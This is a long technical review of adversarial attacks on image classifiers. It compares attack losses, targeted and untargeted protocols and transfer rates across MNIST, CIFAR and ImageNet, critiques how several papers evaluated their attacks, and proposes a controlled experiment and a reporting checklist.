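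This is almost the same probability difference that failed on most hard targets in Carlini and Wagner's experiment, but the conditions are very different. Xie and colleagues attack adversarially trained networks, which tend to be less confident, so the softmax is less likely to flatten the gradient. Their attack uses the sign of the gradient, so even a small gradient produces a full step, and it has a fixed budget instead of a constant $c$ to balance. It also accepts any wrong class, so moving towards an easier one does no harm. Their attack therefore doesn't show that a probability margin would work well for hard targets.

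The full attack by Xie and colleagues first spends some steps either raising the leading wrong class's probability or lowering the true class's, then switches to the complete loss. On 11 ImageNet networks, this single attack gave robust accuracies only 0.08 to 0.34 percentage points above AutoAttack's. They report that it takes 3% of AutoAttack's running time, which makes evaluation on a million images practical.

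The million pictures come from a collection of captioned web images and have no ImageNet labels, so Xie and colleagues compare the network's prediction for each attacked image with its prediction for the clean one. This measures how stable the predictions are, and a network can score well even if it makes the same wrong prediction for both images.

### Does the best loss depend on the number of classes?

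Xie and colleagues compared losses on 29 robust networks, using the same 100-step untargeted APGD attack throughout. The table averages their results for each dataset. A positive number in the third column means the margin loss gave the stronger attack. The last column shows how much further the probability margin lowered accuracy than the best of cross-entropy, DLR and the logit margin.

| Dataset | Classes | Accuracy under cross-entropy minus accuracy under margin loss | Gain from probability margin |
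|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 2.0 points | 0.23 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 2.9 points | 0.52 points |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 0.8 points | 1.22 points |

The gain from the probability margin rises with the number of classes, as Xie and colleagues point out. The ImageNet results alone don't isolate the effect of class count, because ImageNet also has larger images, different networks and half the perturbation budget. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are a better test because they have the same image size and budget. In all five pairs of networks that share an architecture and a source paper, the gain was larger with 100 classes than with 10.

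The third column has no such trend. Most of the average difference on ImageNet comes from one network, whose accuracy was 7.7 points higher under cross-entropy than under the margin loss. Without that network, the two losses are practically tied. An evaluator who chose a margin loss because it was stronger on CIFAR would gain almost nothing on most of these ImageNet networks.

Yu and colleagues add MNIST to the comparison, again with 100 steps of untargeted PGD. On all five MNIST networks, cross-entropy was stronger than both DLR and the margin loss, the latter by 0.09 to 0.24 points. On CIFAR-10, the margin loss was stronger than cross-entropy on 12 of 15 networks, often by one or two points. MNIST and CIFAR-10 both have 10 classes, so the number of classes can't explain this reversal. Cross-entropy was 0.08 points stronger on one of the two ImageNet networks, and the margin loss was 2.16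 points stronger on the other.

The scale of the logits seems to matter more. Yu and colleagues' loss is cross-entropy with the logits rescaled at every step to reduce rounding errors, much as *Logit Margin Matters* does for targeted attacks. It was stronger than ordinary cross-entropy on every network they tested, including all five on MNIST. On the two ImageNet networks, it lowered accuracy by 2.1 and 3.6 points more than ordinary cross-entropy did. Much of cross-entropy's apparent weakness therefore comes from the scale of the logits.

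A loss poorly matched to a particular network can weaken an attack far more than it does on average. Across 43 networks with $L_\infty$ defences, Croce and Hein measured an average robust accuracy of 54.0% under APGD with cross-entropy, 49.5% with the margin loss and 48.5% with DLR. On individual networks, the margin loss was up to 21 points weaker than DLR and never more than 5 points stronger. Under $L_2$ budgets, the choice of loss made little difference.

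All of these comparisons use untargeted attacks. Yu and colleagues' theory also covers targeted attacks, and it implies that the best scale changes during the attack. Until the target class has the largest logit, scaling the logits up reduces the relative rounding error, up to the point where small probabilities round to zero. Once the target class has the largest logit, logits that are too large shrink the gradient. They didn't run targeted experiments, so whether rescaled cross-entropy would also raise the hit rate for a random ImageNet target is untested.

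## Targeted attacks tested on a different model

Researchers have tried rescaled cross-entropy with ImageNet targets, but mostly in transfer tests. In these tests, an attack creates images using the gradients of one model, the source, and the evaluator then tests them on another model, the victim. The victim often misclassifies the images without assigning them to the target class.

### The first ImageNet experiments

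Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, ran the first study of targeted transfer on ImageNet. They took 100 validation images that five networks all classified correctly and gave each image one target class, chosen by hand to be far in meaning from the true class. They attacked each network and tested the resulting images on the other four. The root-mean-square change was about 23 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, more than the later standard budget of 16 allows.

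The source network classified every targeted image as its target class. The other networks did so for between 0% and 4% of the images, with an average of 1.6% over the 20 pairs of networks. On untargeted images with changes of about the same size, the other networks had 5% to 39% accuracy, with an average error rate of about 80%.

These two results come from different sets of images, but a test on Clarifai, a commercial image classifier, measured both outcomes on the same images. Of 100 targeted images made using VGG-16, 57% got labels unrelated to the true class, and only 2% got labels close to the target. Clarifai's labels differ from ImageNet's, so Liu and colleagues judged the matches manually.

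Attacking four networks at once, by raising the average probability they gave the target, worked better. The fifth network then gave the target for 11% of images when it was GoogLeNet and up to 46% when it was ResNet-50. The changes to the images were also larger, at about 30, but larger changes hadn't helped in attacks on a single network. Untargeted attacks on four networks left the fifth with at most 6% accuracy, using changes of about 17.

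### Why the target gets lost

To look for an explanation, Liu and colleagues altered a photograph of an anemone fish along two directions, one of them VGG-16's gradient, and recorded each network's label at every point. The area where the label stayed correct had a similar outline for all five networks, so a change that makes one network mislabel the image will often make another mislabel it too. Farther out, the networks gave different wrong labels.

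In the direction of a targeted attack on four networks, the fifth network also had an area with the target label, but it was much smaller. This result comes from only one photograph, but it fits the hit rates. An error only requires leaving an area that the networks largely share, whereas a target hit requires landing in one that they share much less.

Whether a targeted attack transfers also depends on the target class's margin on the source model. If the attack stops just past that model's decision boundary, the target class barely leads, so a small difference between the two models is enough to put another class first.

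With more classes, the target is less likely to remain the top prediction on the victim. Suppose the target leads every other class by 6.4 logits on the source, and each lead changes on the victim by an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 2 logits. The target then stays ahead of nine other classes 99% of the time, but ahead of 999 only about half the time. With a lead of 3 logits, it stays ahead of nine other classes 54% of the time and almost never ahead of 999.

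In practice, the changes aren't independent, and most ImageNet classes score far below the top ones, so the true difference is smaller. But extra classes can only make a targeted attack harder, while an untargeted attack succeeds if any class overtakes the true one.

Transferred images also get the target label by chance less often on ImageNet. If 80% of transferred images cause an error and the wrong labels are random, about 9% would get the target label on MNIST and 0.08% on ImageNet. The 1.6% average in the 2016 experiments is low, but still about 20 times the rate expected by chance.

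### Larger margins and κ

Carlini and Wagner tested whether a larger margin on the source model improves transfer. They trained two MNIST networks, each on half of the training images, and attacked one of them with different values of κ, the margin at which the hinge loss stops decreasing. They then checked whether the other network gave the target label, and whether it gave any wrong label. They report that transfer rose linearly as κ increased from 0 to 20, then levelled off near 100%.

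Confidence is a poor measure of this effect. With 10 classes, a lead of 10 logits gives the target at least 99.96% confidence, and a lead of 20 gives it more than 99.999998%. Most results tables would show these as the same, yet transfer was still improving between them. An evaluator who wants to know why an attack transfers should record the logit margin.

A margin that is large enough for one victim may be too small for another. Against a network trained with defensive distillation, transfer reached 100% only at κ = 40. On ImageNet, Zhao and colleagues found that raising κ generally improved transfer up to a point and then made it worse. The logit loss, which only raises the target's logit, transferred much better than the hinge margin loss at every κ they tried. They suggest that the hinge margin loss also lowers the logits of other classes, which may interfere with raising the target's.

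### Iterations and the logit loss

Zhao and colleagues used the 1,000 images from the 2017 contest, with the one target that the list assigns to each image and a budget of 16. Their attack randomly resizes and pads the image at each step, so that the perturbation depends less on the details of the source. It also smooths the gradient and adds momentum, but the random resizing helped most. These are their target hit rates with ResNet-50 as the source:

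| Victim | Loss | 20 iterations | 100 iterations | 300 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | Cross-entropy | 26.9% | 39.4% | 42.6% |
| DenseNet-121 | Logit | 29.3% | 63.3% | 72.5% |
| VGG-16 | Cross-entropy | 17.3% | 27.3% | 30.4% |
| VGG-16 | Logit | 24.0% | 55.7% | 62.7% |
| Inception v3 | Cross-entropy | 2.4% | 3.8% | 4.1% |
| Inception v3 | Logit | 3.0% | 7.2% | 9.4% |

Earlier studies typically stopped after 20 iterations or fewer, which is usually enough for untargeted transfer. On DenseNet-121, the two losses are 2.4 points apart at that stage but 30 points apart after 300 iterations.

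Stopping an attack early can even reverse the ranking of two losses. In a test of attacks on several networks at once, again with one assigned target per image, a loss called Po+Trip was 5.2 points ahead of cross-entropy after 20 iterations and 3.3 points behind after 100.

The source model affects targeted transfer as much as the loss does. With VGG-16 as the source and ResNet-50 as the victim, the targeted transfer rate after 300 iterations was only 11.2% with the logit loss and 0.6% with cross-entropy. A low rate is therefore weak evidence that the victim is robust.

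### Cross-entropy saturation and logit calibration

Extra iterations help little with cross-entropy loss because its gradient shrinks as the target class becomes more probable. In *Logit Margin Matters*, the transfer rate levels off along with the margin on the source model.

The paper's remedy, logit calibration, rescales the logits before the softmax. The simplest version divides them by a constant $T$. When $T$ is very large, the rescaled probabilities are all close to $1/K$, and the gradient becomes

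$$\nabla_x L\approx-\frac{1}{T}\Big(\nabla_x z_t-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\nabla_x z_i\Big).$$

The sum is roughly zero if the gradients of the different logits cancel out, as *Logit Margin Matters* assumes. This leaves the logit loss's gradient divided by $T$. Dividing by $T$ doesn't affect an attack that uses only the gradient's sign, so raising $T$ gradually moves the attack from ordinary cross-entropy ($T=1$) to the logit loss.

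The experiments use the same 1,000 images as Zhao and colleagues, with one assigned target per image, a budget of 16 and 300 iterations:

| Loss | ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 to VGG-16 | VGG-16 to ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, $T=1$ | 42.7% | 29.1% | 0.6% |
| $T=2$ | 67.7% | 53.9% | 1.8% |
| $T=5$ | 77.8% | 66.1% | 6.9% |
| $T=10$ | 77.0% | 66.4% | 9.7% |
| $T=20$ | 74.3% | 63.6% | 11.1% |
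| Logit | 71.8% | 62.4% | 11.6% |

With ResNet-50 as the source, the best $T$ beats the logit loss by 4 to 6 points, so pushing down the strongest rivals seems to help there, contrary to Zhao and colleagues' explanation for the hinge margin loss. With VGG-16 as the source, the logit loss does slightly better than any of these values of $T$.

Dividing by the current gap between the two highest logits avoids the choice of $T$. This version gave 76.5%, 65.7% and 12.0% in the same three tests. A third version minimises the angle between the image's features and the target class's weights. It reached 77.2% from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 but only 0.5% from VGG-16 to ResNet-50.

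A follow-up from the same group, *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration* (2024), acknowledges that an attacker with a new source model would have to choose among these calibrations. It proposes normalising the logits instead and reports higher targeted success than with the logit loss.

### High- and low-ranked targets

Zhao and colleagues also chose each image's target by its rank among the source model's predictions for the original image. The second-ranked class is the highest-scoring wrong one, and the 1,000th is the least likely. *Logit Margin Matters* repeated the test with ResNet-50 as the source and DenseNet-121 as the victim, and the last column shows those results.

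| Target's rank | Cross-entropy | Logit | Cross-entropy, $T=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 89.9% | 83.8% | 91.3% |
| 10th | 76.7% | 81.3% | 88.7% |
| 200th | 49.7% | 75.0% | 77.1% |
| 500th | 43.1% | 71.0% | 75.8% |
| 800th | 37.0% | 65.1% | 70.1% |
| 1,000th | 25.1% | 52.8% | 58.8% |

The logit loss succeeds about twice as often as ordinary cross-entropy when the target is the least likely class. An evaluator who tested only the second-ranked class would conclude that cross-entropy is better.

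The repeat found much lower rates for ordinary cross-entropy, falling from 77.4% for the second-ranked class to 7.0% for the last. These rates are hard to reconcile with the same paper's 42.7% for assigned targets on the same two networks. The repeat's logit-loss rates are within two points of those in the table, so the cross-entropy run may have used different settings.

### One target per image or ten for all

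Zhao and colleagues took about three seconds to run 300 iterations on an image. At that speed, attacking all 999 wrong classes for 1,000 images would take about 35 days on their single GPU, so a transfer study has to limit how many target classes it uses.

The case for using few targets is even stronger when an attack trains a separate generator for each class. *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2021) trains such a generator, called TTP, on 50,000 ImageNet pictures and 1,300 photographs of the target class. The generator learns to alter the pictures so that a fixed network's outputs for them resemble its outputs for the photographs.

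The main test on all source classes uses ten targets. For each target, the 49,950 validation images from other classes are altered, and the ten hit rates are then averaged. Two other versions are also defined, one with fewer source classes and one with 100 targets.

The two protocols are good at estimating different things:

| Protocol | Image–target pairs | Pairs of true and target class | Best suited to estimating |
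|---|---|---|---|
| One assigned target for each of 1,000 images | 1,000 | At most 0.1% of all pairs | The average over many targets |
| Ten targets for all validation images | 499,500 | 1% of all pairs | The hit rate for each of the ten targets |

With 49,950 images, the standard error of the hit rate for one target class is at most 0.22 percentage points. But the average over ten classes can be far from the average over all 1,000. If hit rates differ between classes with a standard deviation of 20 points, as they did for UnivIntruder's five ImageNet targets, the average over ten randomly chosen classes has a standard error of 6.3 points. Using a hundred classes would reduce it to 2 points. On MNIST, ten targets cover every class, so the choice of classes adds no error.

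Zhao and colleagues tested the logit loss under both protocols with ResNet-50 as the source, using their own 1,000 images each time. The attacks succeeded on VGG-16 62.7% of the time with assigned targets and 72.5% of the time with ten shared targets. The ten classes may be easier to target than average, so the two percentages shouldn't appear in one ranking.

With the same ten targets and DenseNet-121 as the victim, TTP reached 79.6% at a budget of 16, compared with 75.9% for the logit loss. At a budget of 8, the logit loss did better, reaching 44.5% compared with 37.5% for TTP. Zhao and colleagues suggest that TTP depends more on drawing patterns typical of the target class, which is difficult with a small budget.

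Calibration also improves generators. *Logit Margin Matters* trains generators with cross-entropy and tests them on ten targets, with 49,950 images for each target and a budget of 16. The average hit rate over four victims was 76.0% with ordinary cross-entropy, 79.7% with TTP's loss and 90.2% with cross-entropy at $T=5$. The paper's averages are higher because they include the source network, on which every version succeeded at least 97% of the time.

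### Results from 2025 and 2026

*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent benchmark comparison. It uses the contest images with one assigned target each, a budget of 16/255, and 300 steps for iterative attacks. The source model is ResNet-50. ViT and Swin are vision transformers, and the last column is for an adversarially trained network.

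| Attack | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | ViT | Swin | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit loss | 22.8% | 19.4% | 2.4% | 10.5% | 0.1% |
| CFM, which mixes in features of clean images | 54.2% | 46.9% | 21.6% | 46.0% | 0.2% |
| Everywhere, which attacks many regions of the image | 64.2% | 44.5% | 23.0% | 54.7% | 0.2% |
| M3D, a generator | 89.2% | 59.0% | 32.5% | 60.5% | 0.2% |
| L2T, which transforms the image | 80.5% | 79.4% | 41.5% | 84.3% | 0.2% |

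The benchmark's formula for attack success counts any wrong label, but these rates must count only images classified as the attacker's target. The adversarially trained network misclassified about 40% of images even under weak untargeted attacks, so a rate of 0.2% can't include every error. That 40% barely changed from one weak attack to another, which suggests that the network would have misclassified most of those images without any attack.

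Wang and colleagues describe Everywhere as the state of the art among attacks that transform the image, but L2T, an untargeted method adapted to targets, has much higher success rates in their own results. Their logit-loss result for VGG-16 is 40 points below Zhao and colleagues' result, although both used the same images, budget and number of iterations. In the benchmark, the logit loss hit only 57.2% of targets even on the source model, so the implementations or network weights probably differ. Wang and colleagues recommend newer ResNet weights, which are more robust.

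They also reran the 2016 method of attacking several networks at once, which was the first to make ImageNet targets transfer in large numbers. On four vision transformers, which are newer architectures, its untargeted images caused errors 32% to 68% of the time. When each image had one assigned target, the attack hit that target at most 0.9% of the time.

Xu and colleagues used a very different protocol in 2025. They aimed every ImageNet image at one class, "hen", with a default budget of 32/255. Four attacks appear in both studies with ResNet-50 as the source, and their hit rates on VGG networks show how much the protocol can matter:

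| Attack | One assigned target per image, 16/255 | "Hen" for all images, 32/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Logit loss | 22.8% | 27.0% |
| Logit calibration | 21.9% | 35.6% |
| SU, which also attacks a random crop | 6.2% | 38.5% |
| FFT, which fine-tunes internal features | 11.5% | 78.6% |

FFT succeeds half as often as the logit loss in the first column and almost three times as often in the second. The larger budget, the choice of an easy class and differences in implementation probably all contribute to this reversal.

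UnivIntruder, which uses CLIP as its source model, averaged 69.7% across seven types of victim model with "hen" as the only target. The best competing attack, a generator called CGNC, averaged 66.9%. Most of UnivIntruder's lead came from ViT networks, where it reached 63.4% and CGNC reached 27.5%. On Swin networks, CGNC led 49.1% to 40.8%.

Xu and colleagues also tested UnivIntruder on CIFAR-10, with "ship" as the only target and the same 32/255 budget. Its success rate averaged 96.5% on CIFAR-10 and 67.1% across the ImageNet networks in their main test. They attribute the lower ImageNet rate to its many similar classes. The target was among the top five labels for 95.4% of the ImageNet images, which is consistent with a target being harder to keep in first place among 1,000 classes. But each average covers a single target class, and the datasets also differ in image size, so the number of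 classes may not explain the whole 29-point difference.

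## Checking a paper that reports both datasets

Papers that test an attack on both MNIST and ImageNet often change more than the dataset. In *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective* (2023, last revised November 2024), Zhang, Zhang and Wischik ran targeted attacks with the hinge margin loss on MNIST and untargeted attacks with cross-entropy on ImageNet. They explain both choices, so the paper is good to practise on.

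Their attack has no perturbation budget. It draws new images from a probability distribution:

$$p_{\text{adv}}(x)\;\propto\;e^{-c\,f(x,t)}\;p_{\text{dis}}(x)$$

Here $f$ is the loss for target class $t$, and $c$ is its weight. The first factor is larger for images that the classifier assigns to the target, and the second is larger for images that resemble the original. If $p_{\text{dis}}$ is a bell curve centred on the original image, the most probable image minimises the squared $L_2$ distance plus $c$ times the loss, much as in Carlini and Wagner's attack. Zhang and colleagues replace the bell curve with a generative model, a network that learns to produce variations on the original. Their images can therefore differ from the original in many pixels and still look natural.

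### What changed between the datasets

| | MNIST | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Each of the nine wrong classes | Any wrong class |
| Images per method | 20 × 10 × 9 = 1,800 | 1,000 |
| Loss | Hinge margin, κ = 0 | Cross-entropy |
| Network under attack | Adversarially trained | Standard ResNet50 |
| Generative model | Energy-based | Diffusion |
| Question for human judges | Which digit is this? | Which of these two pictures did a computer modify? |
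| White-box success of their attack | 100% | 84.5% to 91.3% |

The 1,800 MNIST images come from 20 originals of each of the 10 digits, with one attack per original for each of the 9 wrong classes. Zhang and colleagues trained the energy-based model, which scores how likely an image is, on shifted, rotated and distorted copies of each original. The diffusion model, which makes a picture by removing noise in steps, was already trained on many other pictures before they fine-tuned it on each original. The ImageNet rates of 84.5%, 88.4% and 91.3% are for $c$ = 5, 10 and 20.

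The human results for the two datasets measure different things. On MNIST, judges recognised the original digit in 92.6% of the attacked images. On ImageNet, they mistook the original for the modified picture in 25.4% to 31.2% of pairs, where 50% would mean that they couldn't tell the two apart. A digit can be visibly distorted and still readable, so a high recognition rate doesn't imply that the changes are hard to see.

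### The reasons for the changes

Zhang and colleagues say they switched to untargeted attacks on ImageNet because attacking each of 1,000 classes is impractical and other studies also report untargeted attacks. But an evaluator could still attack one random class per image. Even attacking several would take less work than it seems, because the fine-tuned model depends only on the original picture and can be reused for every target.

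The second, stronger reason is that Zhang and colleagues compare their attack with four other attacks that change an image's colours (NCF, cAdv, ACE and ColorFool), which researchers normally run without a target.

They changed the loss because of what they call a "shadow". An adversarially trained MNIST network has learned the shapes of the digits so well that an attack targeting the 6 tends to draw a faint 6 over the original. The hinge margin loss with κ = 0 should reduce this because it stops rewarding a clearer 6 once 6 is the top class, whereas cross-entropy continues to reward it. They argue that ImageNet pictures are more varied and the classifier is less able to generate its classes, so they could use cross-entropy there and get higher confidence in the target.

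The paper's pictures suggest that the shadow depends on how the network was trained as well as on the dataset. When Zhang and colleagues generated images from the classifier alone, the adversarially trained MNIST network produced clear digits, while a standard one produced indistinct shapes. Their ImageNet network was also a standard one, so an adversarially trained version might have shadows too.

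The hinge loss also doesn't remove the shadow on its own. ProbCW, one of the MNIST baselines, combines the hinge loss with a bell curve around the original, and Zhang and colleagues report noticeable overlapping shadows in its images. Their own attack uses the same loss but replaces the bell curve with a generative model, so the generative model probably accounts for much of the improvement. They didn't test cross-entropy with the generative model on MNIST, which would have shown how much the loss contributes.

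The claim about confidence is plausible, but the paper reports no confidence measurements and no comparison of losses on either dataset. An untargeted success rate also doesn't depend on confidence in a target. Even with measurements, confidence would be hard to compare across the two datasets, because the same lead in logits gives less confidence when there are more competing classes.

### Where the 100% comes from

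On MNIST, Zhang and colleagues drew many images for each original and target, and discarded those that the network didn't assign to the target. They ranked the rest by how strongly a second classifier still recognised the original digit, kept the top κ percent, and chose the ones that the energy-based model considered most likely. (This κ is a percentage, unrelated to the κ in the hinge loss.)

Any attack that sometimes succeeds will reach 100% this way if it can draw enough images. If only 5% of draws fooled the network, 100 draws would include at least one success 99.4% of the time. The paper doesn't give the share of draws that succeeded, which would be the informative number.

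The other three MNIST attacks had no such filter. PGD succeeded on 25.3% of its 1,800 images, ProbCW on 30.2%, and stAdv, which moves pixels instead of recolouring them, on 29.4%. These rates include the failures, so they can't be compared with the 100%, even though the dataset, network and targets are the same.

The filter also affects the transfer results, because every image from Zhang and colleagues' attack had already fooled the first network, while most of the baseline images hadn't. The table shows in brackets the highest transfer rate each baseline could have had if its failures had been discarded too, calculated by dividing its transfer rate by its white-box rate.

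| Second network | PGD | ProbCW | stAdv | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same design, standard training | 15.1% (60%) | 17.4% (58%) | 16.3% (55%) | 61.4% |
| ResNet, standard training | 10.2% (40%) | 10.9% (36%) | 12.5% (43%) | 24.3% |
| ResNet, adversarial training | 7.2% (28%) | 8.8% (29%) | 11.5% (39%) | 18.5% |
| Certified defence | 10.7% (42%) | 12.3% (41%) | 20.8% (71%) | 39.2% |

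The true filtered rates could be lower, because some images that failed on the first network may have fooled the second. But on three of the four networks, all three baselines could have beaten Zhang and colleagues' attack after the same filtering. So the reported lead of up to 46 points is weak evidence that their images transfer better. A fair test would give every attack the same number of draws or restarts, or count only the first attempt. The paper also doesn't define transfer success on MNIST, which could mean that the second network assigns the target label or any wrong label.

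### How the ImageNet attack chose its target

Both versions of the ImageNet algorithm in the paper take a target class as an input, although the experiment is untargeted. The text doesn't explain where the class comes from. There are at least three possibilities:

- The attack aims at a random wrong class, and any wrong label counts.
- It aims at the wrong class with the highest logit, and any wrong label counts.
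- It has no target and lowers the probability of the true class instead.

If the attack used a random target, the 84.5% to 91.3% would be misclassification rates under a targeted attack, and an untargeted attack might cause more misclassification. The argument about confidence in the target class wouldn't apply if the attack had no target.

The paper's code repository, AdvPP, narrows this down only slightly. Its published run command passes the original image's label to the sampling script, `sample_tweedie.py`, but no target. If the attack has a target, the script must set it internally, so an evaluator reproducing the test would need to look there. The command doesn't specify ResNet50 either, although the script may load it separately.

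The command differs from the paper in two other ways. It draws six images for each original, whereas the paper describes one. If an original counted as a success when any of its six draws worked, the success rate would be higher than for a single draw. The command also takes the first file in each of 1,000 class folders, whereas the paper describes a random selection of pictures without people, though someone may have prepared the folders that way beforehand.

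The paper doesn't mention removing images that ResNet50 already misclassified. If a quarter of the 1,000 originals were misclassified, about the share in Shamsabadi and colleagues' test, and stayed misclassified after the attack, a success rate of 84.5% would mean the attack succeeded on 79% of the images that the network had classified correctly.

### Which comparisons hold

The comparisons between attacks on ImageNet are the most reliable in the paper because every attack used one untargeted image per original, the same ResNet50 and the same question for the judges. NCF had the highest white-box success (94.2%) and the highest average success on eight other networks and defences (66.2%), but its images fooled the judges only 2.6% of the time. Zhang and colleagues' attack averaged 51.6% to 59.6% on those eight and fooled the judges much more often. Raising $c$ from 5 to 20 made their attack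 transfer better but made the changes easier to notice, so a fair comparison uses the transfer success and the rate of fooling the judges from the same setting of $c$.

An independent study supports the human results. In *SCOOTER*, people rated single images from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Zhang and colleagues' attack scored best of the six tested, averaging −0.52, compared with −1.67 for cAdv and −1.69 for NCF. People could still tell its images from real ones, which averaged 0.59 in the same test.

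The success rates of 100% on MNIST and 84.5% to 91.3% on ImageNet aren't comparable. The MNIST rate is 100% because it excludes failed attacks, and the rule for choosing targets and the network's training also differ. Later tests suggest that changing either the target rule or the training can shift a success rate by far more than the 9 to 16 points between the two datasets.

Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues (2025) ran a targeted attack on ImageNet in *Concept-based Adversarial Attack*. They paired images of 26 objects with each of 30 randomly chosen target classes, giving 780 image–target pairs. *SCOOTER* ran an untargeted attack, but against an adversarially trained ResNet-50, using 2,966 images.

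| Attack | Untargeted, standard ResNet-50 | Random targets, standard ResNet-50 | Untargeted, adversarially trained ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Zhang and Wischik | 84.5% to 91.3% | 26.0% with one draw, 59.2% with ten | 8.1% |
| NCF | 94.2% | 1.2% | 92.2% |

NCF does better in both untargeted tests and far worse with random targets. It can recolour a picture until the classifier makes some mistake, but it almost never gets the classifier to predict a chosen class. If the 2024 paper had used random targets on ImageNet, it would probably have ranked the two attacks in the opposite order.

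The three tests use different images, so the target rule and the training may not explain all of these differences. *SCOOTER* kept only images that its network classified correctly with high confidence, which makes them harder to attack. But NCF's success barely fell on those images, while the other attack's fell by at least 76 points. A change of network can therefore greatly affect one attack's success while barely affecting another's.

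In the middle column, going from one draw to five raised the target hit rate from 26.0% to 50.4%, and ten raised it to 59.2%. If every pair of image and target had the same 26% chance on each draw, at least one of ten draws would succeed 95% of the time. The actual rate is much lower, so some pairs must be much harder than others. Success on other networks was so rare that *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* counts a transferred image as a hit if the target is among the top five labels. Even then, the rate for the older attack on VGG19 was 2.4%, compared with 70.8% to 79.7% in the untargeted test, where any wrong label counted.

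### An experiment to separate the causes

To find out why the results differ between datasets, an evaluator can test both target rules and both losses on three versions of the task:

- MNIST, with its ten classes.
- ImageNet with ten classes. For each image, the evaluator keeps the logits of the true class and nine random wrong classes, and ignores the other 990.
- ImageNet with all 1,000 classes, using the same images and the same network.

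The two ImageNet versions differ only in the number of classes. The target should be one of the nine random wrong classes, so that each image has the same target in both versions. A fixed subset of ten classes would be simpler, but the result would depend on whether those classes were similar, such as ten dog breeds, or unrelated.

The targeted runs minimise each loss for the target class. In the untargeted runs, the hinge version lowers the true class's logit relative to the highest wrong-class logit until that wrong class leads by κ, and the cross-entropy version lowers the true class's probability.

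Everything else should stay as similar as possible across the two datasets. Both need adversarially trained networks, the same type of generative model and one draw per image, with failures included. The evaluator should use only images that the network classifies correctly before the attack. The same value of $c$ may have a stronger effect with one loss than with the other, so the evaluator should tune it separately for each loss until judges notice the changes equally often. The judges should answer the same question on both datasets.

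With 1,000 images for each of the 12 combinations, the experiment needs 12,000 attacked images. It needs only 2,000 generative models, one for each original image, because the model doesn't depend on the target, the loss or the number of classes. Zhang and colleagues needed 1,200 for their two main tests.

The ImageNet results also provide a check on the attack. For an ideal attack, adding 990 classes can't lower the untargeted success rate or raise the targeted success rate for the same targets. If either rate changes this way by more than chance would explain, the attack is failing to find adversarial examples that exist.

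### Reading the results

The numbers in this table are invented to show how to interpret the experiment. The untargeted columns give success rates, and the random-target columns give target hit rates.

| Task | Untargeted, hinge | Untargeted, cross-entropy | Random target, hinge | Random target, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30% | 31% | 12% | 12% |
| ImageNet, 10 classes | 35% | 33% | 15% | 14% |
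| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 75% | 72% | 5% | 6% |

A paper that changed the same things as Zhang and colleagues would report 12% on MNIST, for random targets with the hinge loss, and 72% on ImageNet, for untargeted attacks with cross-entropy. A reader might conclude that ImageNet classifiers are six times as easy to fool. Changing one thing at a time gives a different picture:

| Change | Success rate | Difference |
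|---|---|---|
| Drop the target on MNIST | 12% to 30% | +18 points |
| Move to ten-class ImageNet | 30% to 35% | +5 points |
| Use all 1,000 classes | 35% to 75% | +40 points |
| Switch to cross-entropy | 75% to 72% | −3 points |

In this example, most of the 60-point gap comes from the number of classes and the target rule. Moving from digits to photographs adds only 5 points when both tasks have ten classes.

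However, the size of each contribution depends on the order of the changes. If the evaluator keeps the random targets until last, moving to ten-class ImageNet raises the rate from 12% to 15%, and using all 1,000 classes lowers it to 5%. Dropping the target then adds 70 points instead of 18. More classes help an untargeted attack and hurt a targeted one, so no single number describes their effect. Publishing all 12 results is better than attributing a percentage of the gap to the number of classes.

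If untargeted attacks with the hinge loss had succeeded 70% of the time on ten-class ImageNet, the extra classes would explain only 5 percentage points. The main cause would then be something else that differs between the datasets, such as the pictures, the image size or the network, and this experiment can't separate their effects.

The loss makes little difference to the rates in the example, and whether a three-point gap is more than chance depends on how many images the two losses disagree on. The loss could still affect confidence. Suppose that, among the image–target pairs that both losses hit, the average confidence is 55% with the hinge loss and 97% with cross-entropy on MNIST, and 45% and 85% on 1,000-class ImageNet. Cross-entropy would then give much higher confidence on both datasets, as Zhang and colleagues expect on ImageNet, without producing more hits. To test their other reason,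 the evaluator could ask judges whether they can see the target digit or object in the attacked picture. If cross-entropy made it visible more often on MNIST but not on ImageNet, that would justify using a different loss for each dataset.

### What to report

A reader can interpret most of these results correctly if the paper gives the following details for each dataset:

- Target rule: how the evaluation chose each target, including any target that an "untargeted" attack uses internally.
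- Number of targets: how many classes the attack tried for each image, and how many draws or restarts it had for each class.
- Count: whether a success means the target label or any wrong label, on the first network and in transfer tests.
- Loss and κ: the exact loss, the value of κ for a hinge loss, and any weight such as $c$.
- Budget: ε and its norm or, for an attack without a budget, the question that judges answered and how often the images fooled them.
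- Filtering: which images the evaluator removed before the attack, such as those that the network already got wrong or that have several valid labels, and which after it.
- Uncertainty: a margin of error that allows for repeated use of the same originals. Zhang and colleagues' 1,800 MNIST images come from only 200 digits, so they are less informative than 1,800 separate ones.
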